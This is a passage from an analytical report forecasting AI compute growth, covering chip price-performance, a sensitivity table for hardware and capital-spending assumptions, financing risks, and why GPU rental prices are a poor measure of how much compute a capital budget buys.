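The price-performance trend is based on decades of chips and may not describe the ones on sale in 2026. Based on SemiAnalysis' figures for cost of ownership, a dollar spent on Rubin buys 80% more FP8 arithmetic than one spent on the GB200, but 18% less BF16 arithmetic.

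The check also isn't independent of the sales data it seems to confirm, because much of Nvidia's revenue is the hyperscalers' capital spending, recorded by the seller instead of the buyer. Epoch AI divides that money by chip prices, and the check multiplies it by a trend in performance per dollar of chip price. An error in the assumed prices could shift both estimates in the same direction.

### What would change the forecast

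The table changes one input at a time, starting from growth of 2.5 times a year.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in new compute | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.5× | 9 |
| Systems cost 17% more | 2.1× | 11 |
| HBM shortage cuts chip shipments by 15% | 2.1× | 11 |
| Capital spending grows 1.4-fold instead of 1.8-fold | 1.9× | 13 |
| Capital spending stays flat | 1.4× | 26 |
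| Growth counted in work done for AI agents | 4.4× | 6 |

The 17% is the price rise that Nvidia reportedly plans for 2027. The HBM row uses the earlier example, in which chipmakers need 77% more memory and get 50% more. Applying both reductions in full could count the same shortage twice. If memory makers raise prices until demand matches supply, the shortage reduces the number of chips sold through the higher price.

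Delivered performance can raise or lower the result. A lengthening software lag would slow growth, but Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, using Epoch AI's sales data and an index of how well each chip serves models. Applying the ratio of these two figures to the starting case gives the 4.4 in the table. This higher rate suits a forecast of how many agents the world could run, but would greatly overstate growth in training compute.

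Financing is the largest downside risk to the forecast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to fund further growth by borrowing, issuing shares or drawing on savings. Epoch AI also puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. If spending kept growing at the 2026 rate of 1.8 times a year and the world economy stayed the same size, it would reach about 10% of output by 2030, so a forecaster shouldn't extend that rate so far.

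If spending stopped growing, the total would be affected more slowly. Suppose the world has 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, after adding 33 million that year. With flat spending and 37% better price-performance, it would add about 45 million more in 2027, and the total would grow 1.9-fold. Even if spending fell by half, the total would grow 1.4-fold. A financial crisis could therefore ruin some builders while the world's compute kept growing, although bankrupt owners might leave some chips idle.

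### Why rents mean different things for this year and next

Rents are deliberately left out of the spending check. According to the a16z figures, B200 rents rose 111% between the start of 2026 and October. A forecaster who adjusted for this by dividing the 1.8-fold growth in capital spending by 2.11 would estimate that the four companies were adding 15% less compute than in 2025, although the sales data show strong growth.

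It is an error to use rental prices to estimate how much compute a capital budget buys, because companies building data centres buy their chips from Nvidia or Broadcom. Only a change in the purchase price, or in the cost of servers and buildings, changes how much compute the budget buys. A higher rent raises the income an owner can earn from the same chip. Rents belong in forecasts for companies that rent, such as a start-up or a laboratory whose contracts are about to end.

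Mixing the two kinds of spending can also count chips twice. Amazon has already recorded the cost of the Trainium2 chips it rents to Anthropic, so a world total that added Anthropic's rent to Amazon's capital spending would include those chips twice.

High rents reduce how much compute a renter gets per dollar now, but they also give builders a reason to order more. A GB300 rented at July's one-year price of $6.75 an hour would earn about $59,000 in a year if it never stood idle. A GB200 with its share of networking and storage cost a hyperscaler about $54,000 in 2025, and a GB300 costs perhaps 10% to 20% more. An owner could recover nearly all of the hardware's cost in a year, before paying for power and the building. Returns like that attract lenders, and the resulting orders add to supply once factories and construction crews fill them.

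How quickly high rents lead to more chips depends on what is scarce. Supply can grow within months if chipmakers have spare capacity. When HBM or packaging limits output, competition among builders mostly raises chip prices, and new supply has to wait for new factories. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) argues that such bottlenecks also delay the point at which it becomes clear whether the industry has built too much.

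High rents in late 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how much capacity will open in 2027, because companies had already ordered most of it and many of the buildings were half finished. They are a better guide to 2028. If the new sites open on schedule and get enough chips, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect AI to become cheaper. Rents could then fall in the same year that the industry adds a record amount of compute, which would mislead a forecaster who took falling rents as a sign of less building.
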